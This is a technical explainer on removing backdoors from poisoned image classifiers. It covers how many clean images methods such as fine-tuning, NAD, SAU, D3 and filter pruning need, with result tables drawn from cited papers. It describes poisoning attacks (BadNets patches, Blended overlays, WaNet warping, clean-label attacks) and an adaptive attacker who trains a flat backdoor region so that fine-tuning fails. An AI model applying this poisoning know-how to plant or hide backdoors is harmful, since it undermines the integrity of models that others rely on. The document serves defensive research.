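# How much trusted clean data backdoor purification needs, and where it can come from

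## What is a backdoor, and what is the clean set used for?

A backdoor is a learned response that makes a machine-learning model give an output the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means altering part of the training data. Backdoor purification is the attempt to remove this response after training, so that the trigger stops working and the model keeps its ordinary performance. Most purification methods need some poison-free data, called the clean set. Whether purification is practical depends largely on how large that set must be and where a defender could get it.

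Much of this research builds on an early demonstration in *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. The backdoor worked on about 90% of the stop signs in their test images. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The detector's average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one without the backdoor. They were worried about people who pay someone else to train a model or download a finished one, because these users would test it on ordinary images and find nothing wrong.

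### A poisoned classifier

Most later experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case. The attacker paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner of 5,000 training images and changes their labels to class 0, airplane, which is the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, is therefore 10%. Someone then trains an ordinary image network on the altered and unaltered images together.

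The resulting network classifies 91.82% of normal test images correctly. When the white square is added to test images of other things, it classifies 93.79% of them as airplanes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences whose settings many papers share, reports 93.65% accuracy on normal images for the same kind of network trained without poison. Someone who has only the poisoned model could easily miss this gap of about two points.

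### Two measures, and why one is not enough

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "airplane", images of airplanes are excluded because "airplane" is already their correct label. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so an ASR of 93.79% means that the model assigns about 8,440 of them to the target class when the trigger is added.

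Purification shouldn't be expected to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to exactly zero, because even a network with no backdoor makes mistakes. If such a network has 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it will classify about 0.7% of non-airplane images as airplanes. An ASR of around 1% after purification is therefore roughly what a model with no backdoor would give.

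A defence has to be judged on both ASR and clean accuracy, because a low ASR is easy to get if accuracy does not matter. A classifier that answers "bird" to every image has an ASR of zero when the target is airplane, but it is right only 10% of the time. Real defences can also lower ASR while losing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues attacked a model with Blended, which lays a faint second picture over the whole image, and started from 93.44% clean accuracy and 97.71% ASR. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that trains a new model on the poisoned data while trying to unlearn the poison, reduced ASR to 0.10% but also reduced accuracy to 74.31%. Vanilla fine-tuning, which is further training of the whole model on the clean set with the ordinary loss and no added defence, kept accuracy at 92.48% but left the model backdoored, with an ASR of 82.22%.

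Zhu and colleagues fold the two into a single score, the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

Here ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in attack success rate and in clean accuracy, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The score is convenient for ranking, but it can hide a large loss of accuracy, so the two underlying figures are more informative. The model that lost 19 points of accuracy gets 0.89. The all-bird classifier, applied to the same attack, would get 0.57, the same score as vanilla fine-tuning.

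Some papers add a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. It can be low even when ASR is low, because the model may assign triggered inputs to wrong classes other than the attacker's target. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an example on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. A pruning defence cut one attack's ASR from 99.49% to 3.94% and kept clean accuracy at 53.84%, but the model classified only 2.38% of triggered images correctly.

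### The defender's position

The defender receives an already trained model. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, distinguish two ways an attacker could have inserted the backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker could only alter the training data, while in outsourced training the attacker ran the whole process and could use any procedure. They cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties, so the second case is plausible.

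The defender has the model's weights and a small clean set, but does not know the trigger or the target label and has no triggered examples. The clean set is too small to train a new model from scratch; otherwise, there would be little reason to repair the old one.

Wei and colleagues write the defender's aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{R}_{cl}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}_{bd}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, the first term is the error rate on clean inputs, the second is the share of triggered inputs that still go to the target label, and λ sets how much the second counts. The clean set lets the defender estimate the first term directly. The second is out of reach, because computing it takes the trigger and the target label. Purification methods differ mainly in what they put in its place, and most of the substitutes also come out of the clean set: its images serve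 as training examples, as a gauge of which parts of the network do ordinary work, or as raw material for guessing at the trigger.

Benchmark tables report ASR, which researchers can measure because they planted the trigger themselves. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can check accuracy on held-out clean images but not whether the backdoor is gone.

The clean set is conventionally 5% of the original training set. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used that figure, BackdoorBench adopted it for its fine-tuning defences, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept it as the standard size. Using the same figure makes papers comparable, but it is not an estimate of the smallest set that would work. The defender also assumes that the set is free of poison, which it may not be.

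### The attacks

Attacks differ in what the trigger looks like and in whether the attacker changes labels. In dirty-label attacks the altered images carry the wrong label. Four of these recur throughout the literature:

- BadNets, named after the 2017 paper, puts the same small patch in the same place on every poisoned image, like the white square above.
- Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) introduced it with a Hello Kitty cartoon and with random noise, and 115 poisoned samples with the noise pattern were enough for an ASR above 97%.
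- SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) adds a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image, so there is no single fixed trigger to look for.
- WaNet bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. It adds no patch or overlay, and it needs an attacker who controls the training as well as the data.

Clean-label attacks alter only images that already belong to the target class and leave their labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find no errors. SIG adds faint sinusoidal stripes to these images. Label-Consistent (LC or CL in some papers) first distorts the images to make their real content hard to learn from, then adds a patch, so the network learns to rely on the patch instead.

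Clean-label attacks alter only images of the target class, which limits how much of the training set they can poison. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, exactly 10% of the set, so a clean-label attack at a 10% poisoning rate alters every image of the target class. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models poisoned with SIG and Label-Consistent had clean accuracy of only about 84.5%, some nine points below normal. A drop of about that size would be expected if the network had never seen an unaltered airplane and misclassified nearly all of them. Vanilla fine-tuning then raised accuracy to about 90%, presumably because the clean set contained unaltered airplanes. When a model poisoned by one of these attacks becomes more accurate after purification, the gain is partly a repair of damage the attack did.

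### The purification methods

Vanilla fine-tuning is the simplest method and the usual baseline. It has no substitute for the missing term. The defender trains the model on correctly labelled clean images and relies on the backdoor fading as the weights change, which happens with some attacks but not others.

Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. In Fine-Pruning, the defender runs the clean images through the model and records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds. Filters that respond weakly to clean images may respond only to the trigger. The defender deletes filters one at a time, starting with the weakest response, until accuracy on a held-back part of the clean set falls below a threshold, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*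 (2021), selects neurons by their sensitivity to weight changes. It searches for small changes to the weights that most reduce accuracy on the clean set, on the hypothesis that such changes affect backdoor neurons most. It learns a mask over the neurons that keeps the loss low with and without those changes, and prunes the neurons with low mask values.

Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set to serve as the teacher. The original model, the student, then trains on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise where in the image each stage of the network responds most.

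Adversarial unlearning tries to reconstruct something that acts like the trigger. I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), looks for one perturbation that causes as many errors as possible when added to all the clean images. It then trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly, and repeats both steps. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) finds a separate perturbation for each image and concentrates on those that push the original model and the partly purified one to the same wrong answer, since any trigger that still works must do the same. Both methods limit the size of the perturbation, so they can miss a trigger that exceeds the limit. Wei and colleagues found that SAU removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the warping changed pixels by more than the limit.

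FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning that move the weights further from their starting values than ordinary fine-tuning does. FT-SAM adds sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it finds the small change to the weights that would most increase the loss on clean images, then updates the model using the gradient computed with that change applied. Large weights get a larger share of the change, because Zhu and colleagues observed that neurons tied to the backdoor tend to have large weights. FST (feature shift tuning), from *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), gives new random weights to the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class labels. The defender then trains the whole network with an added penalty, $\alpha\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle$, which grows as the layer's new weights $w$ come to resemble the original ones $w^{ori}$,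 so the features have to shift to suit the new layer.

### Percentages and counts

Some papers give the size of the clean set as a fraction of the original training set, and others give it as a number of images. These fractions convert to numbers of images as follows, with images per class in brackets.

| Clean-data fraction | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images, 10 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images, 200 classes) | ImageNet-1K (about 1.28 million images, 1,000 classes) |
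|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 (250) | 5,000 (25) | about 64,000 (64) |
| 1% | 500 (50) | 1,000 (5) | about 12,800 (13) |
| 0.1% | 50 (5) | 100 (one for every two classes) | about 1,280 (1) |
| 0.02% | 10 (1) | 20 (one for every ten classes) | about 256 (one for every four classes) |

GTSRB, another commonly used dataset, has 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, so 5% is about 1,960 images. The same percentage can give a defender very different numbers of examples per class. A 5% sample of CIFAR-10 has ten times as many examples of each class as a 5% sample of Tiny ImageNet, although it is half the size overall.

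The definition of the poisoning rate also needs checking, because it varies between papers. In this report, the rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker altered, so 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 of its 50,000 training images. Dunnett and colleagues define it as the ratio of poisoned to clean images, so the same 5,000 poisoned images and 45,000 clean ones give a rate of 11.1%.

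## How can clean data remove a backdoor that it never shows?

Vanilla fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors, even though a clean set contains no triggers. The set therefore has no examples of the backdoor, and no triggered images with correct labels to counter it. The backdoored model also classifies most of the clean set correctly before purification starts. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent. At each step, the defender computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss on clean images is already low, there is no obvious reason for these steps to affect the backdoor.

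### A toy example in which clean data does nothing

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. A classifier decides between "airplane" and "not airplane" from two inputs. The input $x_1$ summarises the ordinary content of the image, and $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The classifier turns a weighted sum into a probability of "airplane":

$$p = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

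Suppose poisoning has left the trigger's weight $w_2$ at 10. For a picture of a bird, $w_1 x_1 + b$ is −4, and the classifier gives "airplane" a probability of 1.8%. Adding the trigger raises the sum to 6 and the probability to 99.75%.

With the ordinary loss, the gradient on $w_2$ from one sample is $(p-y)\,x_2$, where the label $y$ is 1 for an airplane and 0 for anything else. On clean data $x_2$ is always zero, so the gradient is $(p-y)\times 0 = 0$ for every sample, and averaging over more clean images doesn't change it.

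Only weight decay still acts on $w_2$. This routine addition to training shrinks every weight a little at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ (the step size) and decay $\mu$, the update is $w_2 \leftarrow (1-\eta\mu)\,w_2$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999995, and about 99.5% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The model still classifies the triggered bird as an airplane, with a probability of 99.74%. A thousand steps is realistic, since Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 256 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), or about ten steps per epoch. The trigger would stop working once $w_2$ fell below 4, which would take about 183,000 steps with decay alone.

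### What the toy example leaves out

In a real network, the trigger shares features with ordinary images instead of having an input reserved for it. A white square, for example, consists of edges and bright pixels, and filters that respond to it also respond to edges and bright areas in ordinary photographs. Clean images therefore produce gradients on some of the weights that the backdoor relies on, and fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor as a side effect. The amount of overlap varies with the trigger.

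Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) described both situations in *Fine-Pruning*. They found neurons that fired for triggered inputs but stayed dormant for clean ones, and argued that fine-tuning would leave their weights unchanged, much as in the toy example. They also built an attack that forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use, whose weights fine-tuning should change.

Their results fit this account only in part, so dormant neurons can't be the whole explanation. For traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the ordinary attack from 99% to 92% and that of the shared-neuron attack from 90% to 42%. For speech recognition, fine-tuning reduced the ordinary attack more, from 77% to 44%, compared with 78% to 52% for the shared-neuron attack. In face recognition, fine-tuning alone took the ordinary attack from 100%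 to zero, although the dormant backdoor neurons were clearly visible in that network.

In a real network, the inputs to a weight are rarely all zero, but the other factor in the toy gradient, $(p-y)$, is small on most clean images because the prediction $p$ is already close to the correct label $y$. The gradients are therefore small throughout the network. Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network. All were very small, and those of the backdoor-related neurons were about the same size as the rest. Fine-tuning barely changed the weights of either group.

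More recent tests show that the outcome varies with the attack. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD to CIFAR-10 models in BackdoorBench's standard set-up and counted a backdoor as removed if ASR fell to 5% or less. All three methods succeeded on all eleven BadNets models, but on 23 models poisoned with four other attacks, including Blended, they succeeded once in 69 attempts. The BadNets result also depends on the set-up. In the paper's own implementation, which used a slightly different network and a 5% poisoning rate, the same fine-tuning settings removed the backdoor from one model in eight.

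### Moving away from the starting weights

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, studied where fine-tuning takes a model. They restate the defender's aim as a difference between two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{cl}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]}_{\text{clean loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{cl}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\Delta),\hat y)\big]}_{\text{backdoor loss}}$$

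Here $D_{cl}$ is the clean set, $\Delta$ the trigger and $\hat y$ the target label. The backdoor loss is low when the model classifies triggered images as the target label, so a purified model should have a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss. Vanilla fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss.

To see what happens to the backdoor loss meanwhile, they fine-tuned four backdoored models and drew a straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned ones:

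$$\theta_t = \theta_{init} + t\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})$$

At $t=0$ the model is the original, at $t=1$ it is the fine-tuned model, and at $t=2$ it has gone twice as far in the same direction. The experiment used all the clean samples available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Between 0 and 1, the clean loss fell steadily while the backdoor loss stayed flat for every attack except BadNets. Between 1 and 2, the backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR dropped, with little increase in the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, within what the paper calls the backdoor region, the neighbourhood of the starting weights in which the trigger still works.

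They explain the late rise with a local approximation. If the starting weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss $L_{bd}$, then

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t) - L_{bd}(\theta_{init}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})^{T} H\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves at the start. Going twice as far produces four times the increase. The approximation holds only near the starting point, and it predicts almost no increase in directions where the loss is flat, which gives an attacker something to exploit.

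Their method, D3, makes distance the goal:

$$\max_{\theta}\; d(\theta,\theta_{init}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{cl}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \le \epsilon$$

The defender searches for weights that are as far as possible from the backdoored weights while keeping the clean loss below $\epsilon$. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target label, because the defender maximizes distance instead of the backdoor loss.

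Strictly enforcing a limit on a network's loss takes too much computation, so D3 instead minimises $-d + \lambda\max(0, L_{cl}-\epsilon)$, where $L_{cl}$ is the clean loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit $\epsilon$. It measures the distance $d$ only in the final linear layer, because moving every layer far from its start would overfit a small clean set. It also keeps the overall size of that layer's weights fixed. Otherwise the optimiser could increase $d$ by multiplying them all by ten, without changing any classification.

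The results below are percentages, measured on CIFAR-10 with a 5% clean set and a 10% poisoning rate. The LF attack adds a smooth pattern without fine detail, and the Input-aware attack uses a generator to make a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after vanilla fine-tuning | ASR after D3 | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 91.32 | 90.77 |
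| Blended | 99.92 | 96.11 | 0.22 | 93.47 | 92.29 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 17.10 | 0.04 | 91.25 | 93.31 |
| LF | 99.28 | 78.44 | 1.31 | 93.19 | 92.37 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 1.72 | 0.06 | 90.67 | 92.96 |
| SIG | 98.27 | 2.37 | 0.00 | 84.48 | 89.99 |
| SSBA | 97.86 | 74.79 | 0.81 | 92.88 | 91.85 |
| Average | 96.91 | 38.86 | 0.46 | 91.04 | 91.93 |

The fine-tuning average of 38.86% is not typical of any attack, since fine-tuning either nearly removed the backdoor or left most of it. The Input-aware figure is hard to reconcile with the line experiment, in which that backdoor seemed stuck. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning left Input-aware with an ASR of 65.85%, so the outcome probably depends on training details as well as on the attack.

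D3's apparent gain in average accuracy comes from three models that started with low accuracy. The SIG attack itself had damaged one of them. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench trains the other two, the WaNet and Input-aware models, without ever lowering the learning rate, which leaves them undertrained. Fine-tuning a model trained on the WaNet schedule but without a working backdoor raised its accuracy by two points. On the other four attacks, D3 lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points on average.

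Wei, Liu and Zha also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoored model into a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the backdoor loss. As they increased the flatness, the attack success rate of BadNets after vanilla fine-tuning rose from 26% to 71%. With D3, it stayed below 2% for BadNets and below 3% for Blended.

### The two jobs of the clean set

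In vanilla fine-tuning, the clean set has to move the model away from the backdoor while preserving its accuracy. Clean images help preserve accuracy because they are samples of the task itself, but they are poorly suited to moving the model because their gradients are small and affect the backdoor's weights only by chance.

D3 moves the model with a distance term, which needs no data because it depends only on the weights, and uses the clean set to preserve accuracy. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, separate the two jobs in a similar way by adding two terms. One pushes the model towards a smoother part of the loss surface, because they found that backdoored models settle in unusually sharp minima. The other discourages large changes to the weights that matter most for clean data. FST moves the model by resetting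 its last layer.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind FT-SAM) derives a formal version from a linear approximation of the network. For complete removal, the updates should point directly opposite to the weight change that installed the backdoor and at right angles to the change that taught the ordinary task. The toy classifier is the extreme case, in which the trigger and the ordinary content use separate weights. Setting $w_2$ to zero would remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy, but clean data gives no indication that $w_2$ is the weight to change. In real attacks the two sets of weights partly overlap, so training on clean data can change the weights the backdoor uses, but removing the backdoor is also more likely to reduce accuracy.

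In the same paper, after three defences had brought ASR down, the researchers fine-tuned the purified models for a few epochs on data with a small number of poisoned samples. ASR went back above 80% in most cases. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning, so the defences had evidently suppressed the backdoor but left much of it in the weights.

Purification needs clean data to preserve a model's accuracy, even if the model has no backdoor. When Xu and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning on models without backdoors, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with a clean set 1% the size of the training set, but by only 0.28 points with the whole training set. When the clean set has few images, many settings of the weights classify all of them correctly but do badly on other images.

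The clean set also protects only the abilities it covers. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports this for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can sort pictures into categories it was not specifically trained on. CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes the model on clean image–caption pairs. Applying it to a CLIP model poisoned with BadNets lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 63.84% to 48.38%.

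### What can stand in for data

A defender with few images can still move the model a long way. In plain gradient descent, the distance covered after $T$ steps is at most

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert \le \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert g_t\rVert$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. A higher learning rate or more steps raises this limit, and neither takes any new data. With 500 images and batches of 256, an epoch has two steps instead of ten, and 500 epochs give the same 1,000 steps that 2,500 images give in 100. In the toy example, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the 183,000 steps to about 18,000.

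Extra steps help less and less, because the gradients shrink as the model fits the few images it has. A high learning rate changes the model more. Super-FT, a fine-tuning method from 2022, begins with a high rate to make the model forget the backdoor and ends with a low one to restore accuracy. In the supplement to their paper, Wei, Liu and Zha interpret the high rate as a less direct way than their own to move the model out of the backdoor region.

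Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered the extreme case, in which a defender adds random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but fine-tuning would then amount to training a new model from scratch, which takes far more data than a purification defender has. Moving the weights far from the backdoored model is easy, and the defender needs the data to keep or rebuild accuracy.

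A defender who accepts some loss of accuracy can therefore manage with less data. In D3 the penalty $\lambda$ controls how much loss is acceptable, with a high value protecting accuracy. Wei, Liu and Zha varied it with the clean set fixed at 5% (results in per cent; the averages cover BadNets, Blended and WaNet):

| λ | Clean accuracy, Blended | ASR, Blended | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
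|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.18 | 0.13 | 90.02 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 92.29 | 0.22 | 92.12 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 92.70 | 1.17 | 92.40 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 92.57 | 4.28 | 92.42 | 2.27 |
| 40 | 92.78 | 23.36 | 92.49 | 9.40 |

On Blended, lowering λ from 40 to 10 reduces accuracy by half a point and cuts ASR from 23% to almost zero. Lowering it further to 1 reduces accuracy by two more points but barely reduces ASR. Removing the backdoor with a smaller clean set also lowers accuracy more. With 1% clean data instead of 5%, D3 still held BadNets to an ASR of 2.31%, but accuracy fell by a further 2.2 points. A claim that some number of images is "enough" is incomplete unless it also gives the accuracy loss.

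The defender has to choose λ without seeing the ASR columns. Tuning it for the best accuracy on held-out clean images would lead to 40, the setting that removes the least of the backdoor. A safer approach is to set a limit on accuracy loss beforehand, then move the model as far as that limit allows.

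## How many clean samples are enough on standard image benchmarks?

The usual budget of 5% of the clean training data began as an assumption about how much a defender might have. When Li and colleagues introduced NAD in 2021, they gave every defence in their comparison the same 5%. Vanilla fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate across six attacks from 99.04% to 37.36%, and NAD reduced it to 7.22%. Both lowered clean accuracy by a little under three percentage points.

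The averages combine very different results for individual attacks. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9.18% for SIG and 75.08% for Label-Consistent. After NAD, it was 2.52% for SIG and 19.63% for the Trojan attack, in which the attacker computes a small square trigger from a trained network's weights.

Li and colleagues varied the size of the clean set and found no abrupt change at 5%. With 20%, or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, NAD brought the average ASR close to zero, while fine-tuning remained about ten points higher. With 1%, NAD left an average ASR of 35.93% and reduced accuracy by 4.69 points. Fine-Pruning barely improved with more than 5%. They attribute this to the narrow last layer of their network, where the same neurons responded to both clean and triggered images, so more data could not help the method separate them.

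Part of the size effect may come from training time. Li and colleagues trained for ten epochs in batches of 64, which gives 400 weight updates with 2,500 images but only 80 with 500. If they used ten epochs at every size, the model with 1% clean data had both less data and fewer updates in which to move away from its backdoored weights.

### Accuracy fails before removal does

A year later, *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that the backdoor could be removed with far less data. Its method, ARGD, extends NAD. The student network copies the teacher's attention maps and also how much those maps differ from one stage to another. The paper compared ARGD with fine-tuning, NAD and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which trains a path through the space of possible weights and takes a model from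 partway along it.

The figures below are clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10. Before any defence, clean accuracy was 81.66 and ASR was 87.53.

| Clean-data fraction | Vanilla fine-tuning | MCR | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.04 / 7.78 | 79.88 / 41.34 | 64.06 / 6.38 | 76.57 / 3.58 |
| 5% | 79.31 / 6.29 | 79.10 / 17.49 | 79.04 / 5.70 | 80.38 / 2.41 |
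| 10% | 80.75 / 6.66 | 80.29 / 14.21 | 80.69 / 5.18 | 81.21 / 3.01 |
| 20% | 82.17 / 4.38 | 82.06 / 7.01 | 82.31 / 3.91 | 82.52 / 2.64 |

The size of the clean set made little difference to ASR for three of the four methods. Cutting it from 20% to 1% raised ARGD's ASR by less than a point but lowered its accuracy by six points. NAD lost 18 points of accuracy over the same range, almost all of it between 5% and 1%. MCR was the exception: with a 1% clean set, it kept its accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place.

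In 2023, Wei and colleagues reduced the clean set much further, to one image per class, and tested SAU, their adversarial unlearning method, on three CIFAR-10 models. The figures are again clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Clean images | Images per class | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 91.32 / 95.03 | 93.47 / 99.92 | 93.19 / 99.28 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 250 | 90.24 / 1.30 | 91.09 / 3.83 | 87.19 / 2.98 |
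| 1,000 (2%) | 100 | 89.24 / 1.31 | 88.82 / 2.53 | 88.00 / 6.79 |
| 500 (1%) | 50 | 83.04 / 2.17 | 87.71 / 5.41 | 88.69 / 2.84 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 5 | 67.86 / 1.41 | 73.95 / 11.62 | 66.69 / 0.30 |
| 10 (0.02%) | 1 | 51.43 / 14.38 | 43.54 / 0.00 | 54.95 / 12.62 |

Averaged over the three attacks, accuracy fell by about three points when the clean set shrank from 2,500 images to 500, and by another 17 when it shrank to 50. ASR rose only from 2.7% to 4.4% over that range. The BadNets model's ASR was as low with 50 images as with 2,500, but with 50 the model misclassified almost a third of ordinary images. A defender would have needed about 2,500 images to keep the accuracy loss to three points, but 500 would have been enough if a loss of about six points was acceptable.

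This is probably because the two uses of the clean set need different amounts of data. A trigger has to work on almost any image, so a search for perturbations that behave like it can succeed with very few images. Ordinary accuracy depends on everything the network learned about ten kinds of object, and five pictures of each show only a little of that. Networks of this type also rescale their internal signals using running averages, and re-estimating those averages from a small set can ruin accuracy. Wei and colleagues kept the old averages to avoid this known problem, but accuracy still fell.

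Small differences in the table mean little, because repeating the procedure can evidently shift a result by more than the differences between neighbouring rows. With 5% clean data, SAU's accuracy on the LF attack was 87.19% in the size test but 90.32% in the main experiment. The apparent rise in LF accuracy as the clean set shrinks from 2,500 images to 500 may therefore be due to variation between runs.

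The last row is hard to interpret. If a model with 51.43% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would classify about 5% of non-airplane images as airplanes without any trigger, so some of the 14.38% ASR for BadNets is probably ordinary misclassification. The ASR of exactly zero for Blended isn't evidence that purification worked, because that model gets more than half of its images wrong and has probably almost stopped predicting "airplane" for any image.

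Even a damaged model keeps much of its original training. Repairing a poisoned model with 50 images gave roughly the same accuracy as training a new, smaller model on 2,500. Li and colleagues' small network reached 61.21% accuracy when trained from scratch on 2,500 images, and Xia and colleagues got 67.51% in the same way. SAU's models, which were larger, kept 67% to 74% accuracy when repaired with 50 images.

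### One image per class

Pruning does better than fine-tuning with extremely small sets. Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Datalimited Configuration*, tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clean images, one for each class. Their own method gives every filter in the network a suspicion score:

$$\text{score} = \text{spectral norm} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{saliency}}{\text{correlation} \times \text{activation norm}}}$$

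The spectral norm is the most a filter's weights can amplify an input, so a filter with a high norm can respond strongly to a small pattern. The other three terms are computed from the ten images. Saliency is how strongly the loss depends on the filter's weights, the activation norm is how strongly the filter responds to clean images, and correlation is how closely its responses follow those of other filters in the layer. A filter gets a high score if it can amplify inputs strongly but responds to clean images weakly and independently of the other filters. The defender removes every filter whose score is more than μ standard deviations above its layer's average.

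The results below are percentages averaged over the BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Label-Consistent attacks. AWM (adversarial weight masking) is a 2022 method designed for this one-image setting. CLP prunes using only the spectral norm, so it needs no data.

| Method | Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 93.40 | 99.94 |
| NAD | 10 | 73.79 | 52.79 |
| ANP | 10 | 78.67 | 50.24 |
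| AWM | 10 | 76.61 | 39.12 |
| CLP | 0 | 87.49 | 6.51 |
| Suspicion score | 10 | 89.08 | 2.40 |

CLP did better with no images than three other methods did with ten. The suspicion score had an ASR four points lower than CLP's and accuracy less than two points higher. The ten images added only this improvement, because the spectral norm is computed from the weights. The low ASR is therefore weak evidence that ten images are enough to locate a backdoor, and better evidence that the backdoor could be detected from the weights in these four models.

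The averages for ANP and AWM don't show that each method failed against at least one attack. ANP cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 2.28% but left Blended at 100%. AWM cut Blended to 6.92% but left BadNets at 64.98%.

Two details weaken the result for the suspicion score. Hashemifar and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different images and ran significance tests, but the tests are hard to reconcile with the table. On Blended, NAD's ASR is 91.39% and their method's is 1.38%, yet the test found no significant advantage over NAD. The method is also sensitive to the choice of μ. They recommend a value between 3 and 4, but at 4 and above the method left the backdoors in the BadNets and Blended models intact.

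### Which images, and how many attacks

With one or two images per class, a single unusual picture can be half or all of what the defender has for that class, so a result from one clean set may be luck. To address this, Dunnett and colleagues (2024) drew ten random clean sets at each of 2, 10 and 100 images per class. They tested sixteen methods on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning rate, in more than 122,000 runs.

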